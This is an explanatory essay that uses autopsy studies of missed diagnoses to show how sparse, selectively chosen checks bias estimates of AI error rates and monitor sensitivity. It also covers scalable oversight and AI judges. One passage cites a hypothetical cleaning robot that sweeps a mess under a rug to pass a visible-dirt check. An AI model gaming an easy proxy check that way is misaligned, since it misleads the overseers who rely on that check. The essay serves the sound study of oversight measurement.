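# What autopsies teach about estimating AI error rates from few and biased checks

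## The problem of judging all cases by the few that are checked

Suppose an AI system produces a million outputs, such as answers to questions or changes to a company's software. Experts check a few hundred of them for errors, and someone uses the results to estimate the error rate for the whole million. How reliable that estimate is depends largely on how those few hundred outputs came to be checked.

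Doctors have had the same problem for about a century. An autopsy can show that a hospital treated the wrong disease, but pathologists examine only a small share of the dead, and doctors and families choose which. Medical statisticians have learned a lot about what can be inferred from such a sample. AI researchers encountered the problem more recently.

### The terms, on 1,000 answers

The ground truth is what is actually true, such as which disease killed the patient or whether the AI's answer was correct. A check is any procedure that compares one output or diagnosis with the ground truth, such as an autopsy or an expert's review. The checking rate is the share of all cases that are checked, which for deaths is the autopsy rate. The error rate is the share of cases in which the diagnosis or output is wrong, and it is hard to interpret unless we know whether it covers all cases or only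 the checked ones.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI answers, 100 are wrong, so the true error rate is 10%. A monitor, an automated system that reads an AI's work and flags some of it for people to review, flags 60 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Monitor leaves alone | 40 | 855 | 895 |
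| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall in machine learning, is the share of true cases that a test or monitor catches, here 60 of the 100 wrong answers, or 60%. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that the monitor does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 60 of 105, or 57%. Precision changes with the error rate even when the monitor stays the same. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, this monitor would flag 6 of them along with about 50 right ones, and its precision would drop to 11%.

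Precision is also much easier to measure than sensitivity. Reviewers can calculate precision from the 105 flagged answers alone. For sensitivity, they also need to find the 40 missed errors among the 895 answers that nobody had a reason to open. *To Err Is Human* (2025) addresses this difficulty in its evaluation of an AI checker that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. To measure precision, people reviewed 316 potential mistakes that the checker had flagged in 60 papers. To measure sensitivity, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers and counted how many the checker found. This gives the checker's sensitivity to planted mistakes, which may be easier or harder to spot than the ones scientists make on their own.

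### Sparse, selective and late

Checks are sparse because human review is slow. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who work with AI coding agents, and 140 of 202 agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code the agents wrote. Only 41 of 203 said they logged or audited the agents' actions.

A small number of checks can be enough when errors are common. If 10% of answers are wrong, 300 randomly chosen checks will usually put the rate between 7% and 13%. But if one answer in 1,000 is wrong, 300 random checks will find no errors about three times in four, and finding none rules out only error rates above roughly 1%. Reviewers have to find about 100 errors to bring the typical sampling error down to a tenth of the error rate. That takes about 1,000 checks when 10% of answers are wrong and 100,000 when 0.1% are.

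*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a related limit for calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Wang writes that better models are harder to audit. If a model makes one error in 1,000 answers, an auditor needs on the order of 1,000 labeled answers before any method can detect a miscalibration as large as the error rate.

Checks are also selective, which can make an AI look worse than it is and its monitor look better. People look at output that a user complained about, that a monitor flagged, or that looked odd. If reviewers read all 105 flagged answers among the 1,000, plus a random tenth of the rest, they would read about 195 answers and find about 64 wrong. The apparent error rate would be 33%, when the true rate is 10%. The monitor would seem to have caught 60 of the 64 known errors, a sensitivity of 94%, when its true sensitivity is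 60%.

Statisticians call this problem verification bias, meaning error in an accuracy estimate that arises because the checked cases differ from the unchecked ones. Autopsy researchers usually speak of selection, meaning that the deaths doctors refer for autopsy differ from the rest. This form of the problem can be called referral bias for short. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) works through a real example. Doctors gave 2,688 patients a heart scan for coronary artery disease, but sent only 471 for angiography, the invasive test that settles the question. Of those 471, 427 had a positive scan. Calculated from the 471 alone, the scan's sensitivity is 97.5% and its specificity is 14%. Neither figure can be assumed to hold for all 2,688, because patients with a negative scan rarely had angiography.

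The third defect is delay. An autopsy comes after treatment is over, and a flaw in AI-written code may surface months after someone approved it. By then the system, or the way of measuring it, has often changed. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, gives a small example. OpenAI had forecast how often its previous model, GPT-5.5, would break content rules in real use. By the time usage data existed, the company had changed its forecasting method too much to test the forecast fairly.

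### Why more of the same checks do not help

Checking more cases reduces random error but doesn't correct for how the cases were selected. Suppose the true error rate is 10%, and wrong answers are twice as likely as right ones to reach a reviewer. About 18% of the reviewed answers will then be wrong, however many there are. With 50 reviews, the margin of error runs from about 7% to 29%, which includes the true rate. With 5,000 reviews, it narrows to between 17% and 19% and no longer includes the true rate. The additional reviews only give a more precise estimate of the error rate among answers that reach reviewers. The bias disappears only as reviewers come close to reading every answer.

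Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination had the same problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose. One recruited through Facebook and drew about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by mail from a list of postal addresses, stayed close to the official figure. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. Its trend was also unreliable, because the error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May.

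*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the Facebook survey's designers, accepts that the survey's estimates were too high and that size does not guarantee accuracy. It objects that the critics' framework ignores sources of error other than sampling, and that no single number can measure a survey's fitness for every purpose. The second objection also applies to AI. A heavily selected set of bad outputs can be good for learning what kinds of mistakes a system makes, but it is unsuitable for estimating the error rate.

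### Random, recorded and hidden selection

How an analyst can deal with selection depends on how the cases were picked. The simplest method is to pick them at random, with every case equally likely to be checked. The checked cases then differ from the rest only by chance, so their raw error rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all cases.

OpenAI reports error rates for the same model on both a selected set and a nearly random sample. Its benchmark of challenging prompts uses conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and the company warns that error rates on it "are not representative of average production traffic." To estimate how common violations would be in use, OpenAI drew past ChatGPT conversations uniformly at random, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labeled the results automatically. It estimated about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per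 100,000 conversation turns. At that rate, a person would have to read about 116,000 random turns to expect ten violations, which makes automatic labels appealing. The sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out conversations that went beyond text.

In a second arrangement, the chance of a check varies, but only with recorded information, such as the monitor's flag, a scan result or the patient's age. Cases with the same record are still chosen at random. For example, the reviewers read every flagged answer and a random tenth of the others. Each error they found among the unflagged answers represents about ten, so they can count their 4 as 40 and add the errors in flagged answers to recover the true total of 100. Statisticians call this situation "missing at random," an unhelpful name, because the selection is random only among cases with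 the same record.

Selection bias is hardest to correct when the choice of cases to check depends on the unknown truth itself, or on something unrecorded that is associated with it. A doctor may skip an invasive test because a patient looks well in a way the record doesn't capture. A developer may open one file out of forty because something about it seems off. Two cases with identical records then have different chances of being checked, and the difference is related to which of them is wrong. Weighting by the record can't correct this bias, and nobody can detect it from the checked cases alone, because the evidence would be in the unchecked ones. Arifin and Yusof describe methods for this situation, but the methods require outside assumptions about how strongly the truth influenced the choice, and one of them yields a range instead of a single figure.

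*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. In machine learning, "selective labels" means data in which an earlier decision determined which outcomes are known. The researchers trained three AI models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to predict which patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. That outcome was available only for patients whom doctors had sent for catheterization, an invasive test. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients but 0.38 to 0.48 among untested patients, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

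When a patient with a normal-looking ECG gets an invasive test, it is usually because something else worried the doctor, such as the symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore go along with serious disease. A model given only the ECG learns this pattern as if it held for all patients, but it is false outside the tested group.

Untested patients have no catheterization result, so Schubert and colleagues scored the models on a different outcome for them, serious cardiac events within 30 days. The change of outcome is unlikely to explain the difference in scores between tested and untested patients, because models trained on forms of heart disease that do show on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71 on the same 30-day outcome.

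Whether selection is recorded or hidden depends partly on whether people write down their reasons. An analyst can adjust for a doctor's reason for ordering the test only if that reason is in the data. The same is true of a reviewer's reason for pulling an AI output from the queue.

### Scalable oversight

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known early statement of the problem in AI research, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They sorted accidents by where the design had gone wrong. In one group, the designers know the right objective, or at least can evaluate it, but evaluation takes too many resources to do often, and the system extrapolates badly from the few samples it gets. They called the task of preventing these accidents "scalable oversight".

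"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The real standard is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training run, so the designers rely on signs that are easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that sweeps the mess under the rug passes. The robot should also throw out candy wrappers but not stray cellphones. Asking the office workers whether they have lost anything is a good check on that, but they will put up with it only occasionally.

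Amodei and colleagues turned this into a research problem in which a learning system sees its score on only a small fraction of its attempts, though its performance on all of them counts. In one version, the system sees scores for a random sample of attempts, perhaps 10% in a first experiment. In the other, it requests the scores it would learn most from. The researchers found the second version more interesting, and for training it probably is. But it brings selection bias back into estimates of overall performance, because the attempts most worth learning from are not typical.

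The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since changed. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. Under that definition, the checker may be unable to tell whether an output is right, and paying for more checks would not fix that. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the older problem will come first, with the volume of AI output threatening to overwhelm human reviewers well before the output exceeds expert understanding. They also report no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

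An increasingly popular way to handle the volume is to have AI do the checking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends handing most oversight to cheaper AI monitors and judges. A judge is a language model that labels outputs as right or wrong in place of a person. The paper concedes that these systems will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they watch. So someone has to estimate how often the judge is wrong by comparing its labels with an expert's, but can afford to do this for only a few cases.

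### Why autopsies

Autopsies are the best-documented comparison because hospitals have performed them at very different rates and recorded what they found. *Closing the gap* reports that major academic hospitals once autopsied more than half of the patients who died there, while most US hospitals now autopsy under 5%. Researchers can therefore see how the measured error rate changes with the checking rate, which nobody can yet do for AI over a comparable period. The fullest attempt to do this is *Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The studies it pooled had an average autopsy rate of about 44%.

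AHRQ also raises a problem with the denominator that a higher autopsy rate would not fix. Published error rates cover only autopsied patients. The right group for judging how well doctors diagnose is everyone they treated in the same period, including those who went home, rather than everyone who died, which most people assume is the ideal. The reviewers found only one autopsy study with any data on this wider group. The other studies leave out, for example, anyone who survived a heart attack that the doctors missed.

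## How autopsy findings are classified as diagnostic errors

An error rate depends on which cases people check and what they count as an error. An autopsy can show that doctors missed the cancer that killed a patient, or that they missed a harmless gallstone. Counting both misses equally gives a poor measure of how well the doctors did.

### Cabot and Goldman

Richard Cabot, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, reviewed the reports of 3,000 autopsies to see which diseases doctors had missed. Cabot (1912) wrote that some mistakes were avoidable and others "almost inevitable," and that some common diseases were hard to diagnose however carefully doctors looked. For the more common diseases, he calculated a "ratio of accessibility," in effect an early estimate of sensitivity among autopsied patients.

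A Chicago physician complained that this was too pessimistic. According to *The Case of Richard Cabot* (1990), a chapter in the medical textbook *Clinical Methods*, Cabot replied in 1913 that anyone who had an independent pathologist criticize 3,000 of their own diagnoses would find the facts just as unpleasant.

Many later studies use a scale from 1983, when Lee Goldman and colleagues compared 100 autopsies from each of 1960, 1970 and 1980 at Boston's Peter Bent Brigham Hospital. They counted major errors, which were missed diagnoses of the main underlying disease or the cause of death. Class I errors were the major errors where a correct diagnosis before death might have changed the patient's outcome. *The Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure* (Shojania, Burton and McDonald, 2002), the full report of the AHRQ review, lists the results with 95% confidence intervals.

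| Year | Autopsy rate | Class I errors | All major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 75% | 8% (4–16%) | 22% (15–32%) |
| 1970 | 71% | 12% (7–20%) | 23% (15–33%) |
| 1980 | 38% | 11% (6–19%) | 21% (14–30%) |

The rates look flat despite two decades of new scans and laboratory tests. But with only 100 autopsies a year, the true change in the class I rate between 1960 and 1980 could be anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 11. The autopsy rate also halved, so the patients in the 1980 sample may have differed from those in the earlier samples.

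Some doctors thought the lack of progress went back even further. In *The Value of the Autopsy*, a letter responding to Goldman's paper, Shapiro, Warburton and colleagues cited a 1919 survey of 600 consecutive autopsies. The survey found "gross errors" of omission in 8% of them. Avoiding these errors would have changed the treatment and possibly the outcome.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because a miss can only be a class I error if a useful treatment exists. Doctors in 1919 had no antibiotics, so many infections they missed would have killed the patient even if diagnosed. Each new treatment means that some misses that would not have affected the outcome before now count as class I errors, even if doctors diagnose as well as they did, so the class I rate can stay flat while diagnosis improves.

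### From request form to grade

Researchers first determine what the doctors believed before the autopsy, using the patient's chart or the autopsy request form. AHRQ left out studies that relied only on death certificates.

*Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?* (Wittschieber, Klauschen and colleagues, 2012), a large study from Berlin, shows the usual steps. The researchers used the autopsy request form, which asks the doctor for the patient's history and the presumed chain of events leading to death, such as a blood clot in a leg vein that travels to the lungs and makes the right side of the heart fail. The form is shorter than the chart, so a disease that the doctors knew about but left off the form looks like one they missed. The researchers think this may have slightly inflated their count of major errors.

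In Berlin, at least one experienced pathologist then performed the autopsy, took tissue from all the major organs to examine under the microscope, and had a senior colleague review the findings. Pathologists normally know what the doctors thought. In *Clinical diagnoses vs. autopsy findings in early deceased septic patients*, an intensive care study, they received the treating physician's written account beforehand and could also read the hospital record.

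Graders then compare the two sets of diagnoses. Two pathologists graded each Berlin case and consulted a senior colleague when they disagreed. If a patient had several discrepancies, only the most serious one counted.

The grade depends on whether the missed disease contributed to the death and whether knowing about it would have changed what happened to the patient. A discrepancy is major if the disease contributed to the death and minor if it did not. Goldman's four classes combine the two criteria, and later researchers added class V for agreement and class VI for cases that nobody can grade. In the table below, the examples for classes I to IV come from *Clinico-Pathological Discrepancies in the Diagnosis of Causes of Maternal Death*, a study in sub-Saharan Africa, and the last two are hypothetical. Eclampsia is a complication of pregnancy that causes seizures.

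| Class | Did the missed disease contribute to the death? | Would knowing have made a difference? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Yes, the patient might have lived longer or recovered | Doctors treated a woman for eclampsia, but she had bacterial meningitis |
| II | Yes | No, she would have died anyway | Doctors treated a woman for blood poisoning, but she had sudden, severe hepatitis |
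| III | No | Yes, the disease needed treatment or would eventually have mattered | A woman with eclampsia also had mild pneumonia from inhaled fluid |
| IV | No | Not for her, but it may interest relatives or public health officials | A woman had an undetected infection with parasitic worms |
| V | Nothing missed | Nothing missed | Doctors diagnosed eclampsia and the autopsy confirmed it |
| VI | Unknown | Unknown | The autopsy produced no clear diagnosis |

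*The autopsy is not dead* (Vignau and Milikowski, 2023) describes a 50-year-old woman who came to a hospital with chest pain. She had had a heart attack without blocked coronary arteries, and a clot from her heart had caused a stroke. Doctors tested her for several clotting disorders, found none, and sent her home on a blood thinner. Two months later she died of a massive heart attack. At autopsy, pathologists found a five-centimeter ovarian cancer of a type known for causing clots. Treating the cancer earlier might have saved her, so missing it was a class I error.

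Their other patient, a 66-year-old man, had weakness and double vision, and doctors treated him for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. A scan then showed swollen lymph nodes in his abdomen, probably from cancer, but he became too ill for a biopsy and died. He had an aggressive lymphoma that had spread to his brain. Vignau and Milikowski put this case in class II because he deteriorated so fast that the right diagnosis would probably not have saved him.

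Yet they also write that earlier identification and treatment could have affected survival in both cases. Both statements can be true if they refer to different times. A diagnosis months earlier might have helped the man, even if one in his last weeks would have come too late. The usual definitions refer only to detection "before death" or "during life", so the grade can depend on how early the grader imagines the diagnosis being made.

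The class also depends on the disease and on how sick the patient was. Khaba, Maaga and Kgokong (2026), in *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis*, graded 51 major errors at a South African hospital. All 20 missed lung diseases, mostly pneumonia, were class I, while all three missed pancreatic cancers were class II. At a Canadian children's hospital, autopsies on 52 children who died in the emergency department found major errors in 15% of cases, none of them class I. Many of the children had arrived in cardiac arrest and a correct diagnosis was unlikely to save them, so the absence of class I errors is not evidence that the hospital's doctors missed less than others did.

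*Concordance between clinical diagnoses and autopsies anatomopathological findings* assigns a death to Class II if no treatment existed, if the patient or family refused care, or if doctors gave the correct treatment without knowing the disease. These situations are quite different, but in each one a better diagnosis would not have changed the outcome.

Definitions of the minor classes vary more between studies. In Berlin, class III meant a disease that needed treatment or would eventually have affected the patient's prognosis. Khaba and colleagues use the same label for a disease that was related to the final illness but did not directly cause death. Rates of minor errors are therefore harder to compare between hospitals.

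### How often autopsies reveal errors

In 2003, Shojania, Burton, McDonald and Goldman published a systematic review of 53 autopsy series. The median rate of major errors, in which doctors had missed something important, was 23.5%, according to Wittschieber and colleagues. The median rate of class I errors, which might have changed the outcome, was 9.0%.

Major error rates ranged from 4.1% to 49.8%, and class I error rates from 0% to 20.7%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the kinds of patients studied. The lowest major error rate matches a series of emergency patients in Massachusetts, and the highest matches a series of patients in Northern Ireland who died around the time of surgery.

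Error rates are somewhat lower in intensive care units, where doctors monitor patients constantly. *Clinical vs. autopsy diagnostic discrepancies in the intensive care unit* (Marcoen, Blot and colleagues, 2024) combined 42 studies with 6,305 autopsies and estimated a class I rate of 6.5% (confidence interval 5% to 8.5%) and a major error rate of 19.3% (15.3% to 24%). About a third of the major errors, then, might have affected the patient's survival.

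The Berlin study is useful because it also reports minor errors. Wittschieber and colleagues recorded 3,299 adult autopsies from five years between 1988 and 2008 and drew 1,800 of them at random for grading. The random draw makes the 1,800 representative of the autopsies, though not of everyone who died. Over the whole period, 49% of the graded cases showed no discrepancy and 4% could not be classified.

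| Berlin | 1988 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| All major (I and II) | 43.4% | 27.1% |
| Minor (III and IV) | 16.4% | 33.0% |
| Any discrepancy | 59.8% | 60.1% |

Over 20 years, the share of patients with a potentially fatal missed diagnosis fell by more than half, while the share with any discrepancy (the major and minor rates added together) hardly changed. Anyone who tracked only whether the diagnoses matched completely would not have seen this improvement.

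Part of the rise in minor errors may come from the grading rule. In 1988, a patient with both a major and a minor discrepancy counted only as major. If doctors later avoided the major error in a similar patient, that patient would count as minor. Wittschieber and colleagues suggest two other explanations: minor discrepancies really increased, and pathologists recorded them more carefully. The patients also changed, with intensive care cases rising from 25% of the graded sample in 1988 to 67% in 2008.

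The effect of the choice of definition is clearest in a set of 272 autopsies from Connecticut in 1980, which appears twice in the tables that Shojania and colleagues compiled. The class I rate was 4.0%. Another method counts an error when the doctors' diagnosis and the autopsy diagnosis fall into different broad categories of the International Classification of Diseases, such as infections or circulatory disease. By that measure, the error rate was 26.8%. Some of these errors were quirks of coding. For example, 15 deaths counted as missed mental disorders because doctors had not coded them as due to alcoholism. If the 28 cases affected by such quirks are not counted as errors, the rate drops to 16.5%.

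Even experienced researchers can mix up the categories. The Berlin paper cites the AHRQ review for a major error rate of 35.4%. For a typical US hospital in 1980, AHRQ estimated rates of 10.2% for class I errors and 25.6% for major errors, which already include class I. The 35.4% figure seems to come from adding the two rates, with a small slip in one of them.

The denominator needs the same care. Khaba and colleagues divide their 51 major errors by all 267 autopsies performed during the study period, which gives 19.1%, and they note that this closely matches the intensive care estimate. But they did not grade cases with incomplete records, so the denominator includes cases that could not have been counted as errors. The error rate among graded cases must therefore be higher than 19.1%.

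### Discrepancies and mistakes

Researchers often call all these discrepancies "diagnostic errors", which suggests that a doctor did something wrong. Wittschieber and colleagues avoid the term for that reason, since discrepancies can also arise because scans and tests have limits or because one disease looks like another. AHRQ uses the term because it is common in the field, but warns that some discrepancies reflect acceptable limits of diagnosis. Nobody had measured how many did when AHRQ published its review.

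*Autopsy Revelation* (Shojania, 2004) describes a case that is hard to classify. A 45-year-old man with a developmental delay came to an emergency department with sudden abdominal pain. His mother, who answered the doctors' questions for him, said a kidney stone had caused the same pain a year before. His blood tests were normal, and painkiller injections helped a lot. The doctor considered gallstones and planned an ultrasound if the pain did not improve. It did, so the man went home, and his mother found him dead the next morning. A stomach ulcer had perforated and caused a widespread infection of his abdomen.

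Shojania thinks the doctor almost certainly settled on kidney stones too early and then interpreted the other evidence to fit that diagnosis. The pain and tenderness were in the wrong place for a stone, and the patient flushed the urine sample, so a test that might have raised doubts was never done. Still, Shojania says that relying mainly on the patient's history and a physical examination "is not inherently wrong," since doctors reach 70% to 80% of correct diagnoses that way.

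To decide whether a missed diagnosis was a mistake, a reviewer has to ask what a competent doctor would have concluded from the information available at the time. Goldman's classes don't depend on that judgment. A doctor who reasons soundly from misleading test results can still get a class I error, and a doctor who skips a necessary test but guesses correctly gets a class V, the grade for full agreement.

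Both kinds of discrepancy are useful for a hospital to know about, but they call for different responses. If doctors overlooked a clear warning sign, training or supervision may help. If the best available test fails to detect the disease, the hospital needs a better test. Shojania adds that when the same miss recurs, a presentation that doctors consider unusual may in fact be common.

### The patients who went home

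The man with the ulcer died at home, and the medical examiner ordered the autopsy. A study limited to deaths in the hospital would have excluded him. If he had survived, the wrong diagnosis might never have been discovered.

The denominator problem that AHRQ raised can distort an error rate even if pathologists examine every death. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with a blood clot in the lungs, doctors diagnose 950 and miss 50, an error rate of 5%. Treatment works well, so only 40 of the 950 diagnosed patients die, while 20 of the 50 untreated patients die. Pathologists who autopsy all 60 will find that doctors missed the clot in 20, or 33%.

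Now suppose a better drug halves the deaths among diagnosed patients, from 40 to 20. Doctors still miss 5% of all clots, but missed clots rise to half of those found at autopsy because fewer diagnosed patients die.

To get around this, AHRQ's reviewers searched outside the autopsy literature for studies that also followed survivors. They found suitable ones for only five conditions: heart attack, blood clots in the lungs, appendicitis, tuberculosis and tears in the wall of the aorta. Doctors' estimated sensitivity was 96% to 98% for heart attacks and 87% to 97% for lung clots. The lung clot estimate came from a registry of 2,454 patients with a suspected or confirmed clot, 61 of whom had a major clot that was found only at autopsy. Doctors did clearly worse on the other three conditions.

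Even the good results somewhat overstate doctors' accuracy. When a patient with chest pain turns out not to have had a heart attack, the study counts the doctor's judgment as correct, even if nobody ever finds out what caused the pain.

### Four errors in an AI-written summary

The two questions behind Goldman's classes apply to AI with little change. Suppose a language model summarizes a long hospital record in one page, and a doctor uses the summary to choose an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia. A reviewer later compares the summary with the full record and finds four errors.

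- The summary omits a severe penicillin allergy. The doctor prescribes a penicillin, and the patient has a dangerous reaction. The error affected the decision, and correcting it would have prevented the harm, so it is class I.
- The summary names the wrong bacterium. This also bears on the choice of antibiotic, but the drug works against both bacteria, so the error is class II.
- The summary leaves out mild anemia. This has nothing to do with the pneumonia, but someone should have followed it up, which makes it class III.
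- The summary gives the wrong year for an old appendix operation. Nothing depends on the date, so the error is class IV, though the developers might like to know if the model often garbles dates.

If the summary should have contained 50 facts and gets 46 right, its accuracy is 92%. A summary with four wrong dates would also score 92%.

The same thing can happen when a hospital compares two systems. In this invented example, reviewers grade 1,000 summaries from each system by their worst error.

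| Worst error in the summary | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | 3 | 30 |
| Class II | 7 | 10 |
| Class III | 15 | 12 |
| Class IV | 35 | 8 |
| No error | 940 | 940 |

Both systems produce error-free summaries 94% of the time, but system B makes ten times as many class I errors. If system B's developers eliminated every class III and IV error, its score would rise to 96% and it would look better than system A, but it would be just as dangerous as before.

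Some parts of the scale need adjusting for language models. Autopsy researchers mostly look for diseases that doctors missed. *Diagnostic discrepancies in clinical practice*, a study of patients with heart failure, defines a discrepancy as a diagnosis found at autopsy that nobody made while the patient was alive. But a language model can also invent an allergy that the patient never had, so reviewers should count inventions separately from omissions. The intensive care study of septic patients similarly separated diagnoses that doctors missed from diagnoses that the autopsy refuted.

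An error's class also depends on where the model is used. If the hospital's prescribing software checks every drug against the patient's allergies, omitting the allergy from the summary does no harm and is no longer a class I error. Some discrepancies are also not the model's fault. If the allergy appeared only in a paper letter that no one had scanned, the summary was still wrong, but the hospital would need to fix its records because retraining the model wouldn't help.

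Checks on AI summaries can also lack a denominator. A hospital that investigates only allergic reactions will miss the summaries that omitted a penicillin allergy when the doctor happened to prescribe another drug, and it won't know how many summaries reported the allergy correctly.

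## Which deaths are autopsied, and how far that biases the count

Many doctors object that autopsy studies find high error rates because pathologists mostly see the puzzling cases. If this referral bias is strong, the error rate could be 25% among autopsied patients but much lower among all patients who die.

While preparing the AHRQ review, Shojania and colleagues raised the possibility of selection bias with a panel of expert advisers. The surgeons on the panel believed strongly that doubt about the diagnosis was the main, and perhaps only, reason for requesting an autopsy. Another adviser agreed that some selection was likely but thought it couldn't account for the error rates.

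Shojania, Burton and colleagues (2005), in *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates*, call the objection plausible but say the evidence supports it only weakly. They rely on studies that asked doctors how sure they were, and on comparisons between hospitals with high and low autopsy rates. Both kinds of evidence support the objection more than the researchers acknowledge, though neither suggests that the deaths without an autopsy are free of errors.

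Families also influence which deaths are autopsied. *Autopsy of Adult Patients Deceased in an Academic Hospital* (2016) covers 958 adult deaths at a Dutch university hospital, where doctors filled in a questionnaire after each one. Doctors did not request an autopsy in 167 cases. They requested one in the other 791, but the next of kin did not consent in 641 of those, so families ruled out almost four times as many autopsies as doctors did. Refusals bias the error rate only if they are related to whether the diagnosis was wrong, which could happen if relatives who distrust the hospital are more likely to agree to an autopsy. Asking doctors how confident they were does not show whether refusals and errors are related.

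Autopsied deaths can also differ from other deaths in their mix of diseases. *Cause of death and the autopsy rate in an elderly population* (Latten, Kubat and colleagues, 2023) covers 59,760 Dutch deaths, of which 6.3% led to an autopsy. The rate varied with the cause of death, the number of contributing causes and whether the patient had a history of cancer. Since some diseases are harder to diagnose than others, this alone can make the error rate among autopsied deaths differ from the rate among all deaths, even if doctors never select cases because they are puzzling.

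### How sure the doctors were

Several hospitals recorded how confident doctors were in a diagnosis before the autopsy. Shojania and colleagues collected the results of these studies, four of which give an error rate for the diagnoses that doctors felt sure of.

| Hospitals | Autopsy rate | Confident diagnoses that the autopsy contradicted or failed to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 75 in England and Wales, 1959 | Not given | 16% |
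| One in Sweden, 1970–71 | 96% | 15% in patients under 70, 34% in patients over 70 |
| District hospitals in Scotland, 1975–77 | 25% | 25% |
| One in Leiden, the Netherlands, 1984 | 47% | 4% |

In all four studies, doctors were wrong more often when they were less sure. The contrast was sharpest in Leiden, where the rate of major errors was 4% in the 185 cases doctors called certain, 15% in the 54 they called probable and 46% in the 50 they called uncertain. *A Prospective Study of 1152 Hospital Autopsies* (Cameron and McGoogan, 1981), which reported on the Scottish hospitals, also found that doctors' confidence was fairly closely related to how often the autopsy confirmed the diagnosis.

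In the English and Scottish studies, autopsies were also less common when doctors were confident. The objection depends on these two facts: doctors can tell to some extent which diagnoses are unreliable, and those diagnoses are more likely to be checked by autopsy.

But confident doctors were still often wrong. The Swedish figures are the best evidence, because pathologists examined nearly everyone who died and the doctors' choices hardly affected which diagnoses got checked. At a hospital that autopsies a quarter of its dead, a patient with a confident diagnosis may be autopsied because something else worried the doctor or the family, as with the heart patients who had normal-looking ECGs. Confident diagnoses in such a sample may be wrong more often than those outside it.

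The 4% from Leiden is harder to interpret. The review also lists a major error rate of 41% among 133 autopsies at the same hospital. Even if those 133 included every uncertain case and every probable one, the three groups' error rates of 46%, 15% and 4% would average only about 24%. The two rates must measure different things, so the 4% may not be comparable with the other figures in the table.

A study of two Massachusetts hospitals in 1984 and 1985 seems to contradict this. Doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and Emerson Hospital in Concord predicted how likely each autopsy was to reveal something unexpected. Their predictions were not significantly related to whether the autopsy revealed a major error.

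One explanation is that these doctors were answering a different question. A doctor who can't decide between pneumonia and a blood clot in the lungs wouldn't be surprised by either finding, while one who is rightly certain that a patient had cancer may have missed the clot that killed them.

Selection may also have hidden a relationship. Researchers could test the predictions only on patients who had an autopsy, about 37% of deaths at one hospital and 26% at the other. If doctors had not sought autopsies for most of the clear-cut cases, the remaining patients would have been more alike, which makes prediction harder.

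The study was also small. The two hospitals contributed 233 autopsies, and about a quarter of them showed major errors. Suppose doctors had expected a surprise in half the patients, and the true error rates were 30% in that half and 20% in the other. A study of this size would fail to find a significant difference more often than not.

Doctors' confidence in a diagnosis is a better guide to errors than their views on whether an autopsy is needed. At a teaching hospital in Edinburgh in 1978, doctors made fewer errors when they were confident, but the autopsies they considered necessary revealed errors no more often than the ones they considered unnecessary. In Bergen, Norway, doctors rated an autopsy as essential in only 45% of the cases they called uncertain. They evidently considered more than doubt about the diagnosis, so a hospital that autopsies the "necessary" cases may be selecting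 for errors less than its doctors think.

AHRQ concludes from these studies that doctors cannot reliably predict which autopsies will be informative. Shojania and Burton (2004), in *The Persistent Value of the Autopsy*, say doctors can predict this modestly well, which fits the confidence studies better.

### Comparing hospitals with high and low autopsy rates

If doctors send the most doubtful cases to autopsy first, the error rate among autopsied patients should fall as a hospital performs more autopsies and reaches the less doubtful ones. Shojania and colleagues tested this with a regression across the autopsy series they had collected. They modeled the odds of an error (the number of autopsies with an error divided by the number without one) using the autopsy rate, the year, the kind of patients and whether the hospital was in the US, plus a random term for other differences between studies.

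With the other factors held constant, each increase of 10 percentage points in the autopsy rate was associated with a 12% fall in the odds of a major error (95% confidence interval 6% to 17.5%). The odds of a class I error fell by 7.8%, but this could be due to chance, since the interval runs from an 18% fall to a 4% rise.

For a US hospital in 2000, the model predicts that raising the autopsy rate from 5% to 15% would lower the major error rate from 22.9% to 20.7%. AHRQ calls the effect "relatively modest," which is fair for a single 10-point increase. But the effects compound, and a hospital that autopsies 5% of its dead would need nine and a half such increases to autopsy them all.

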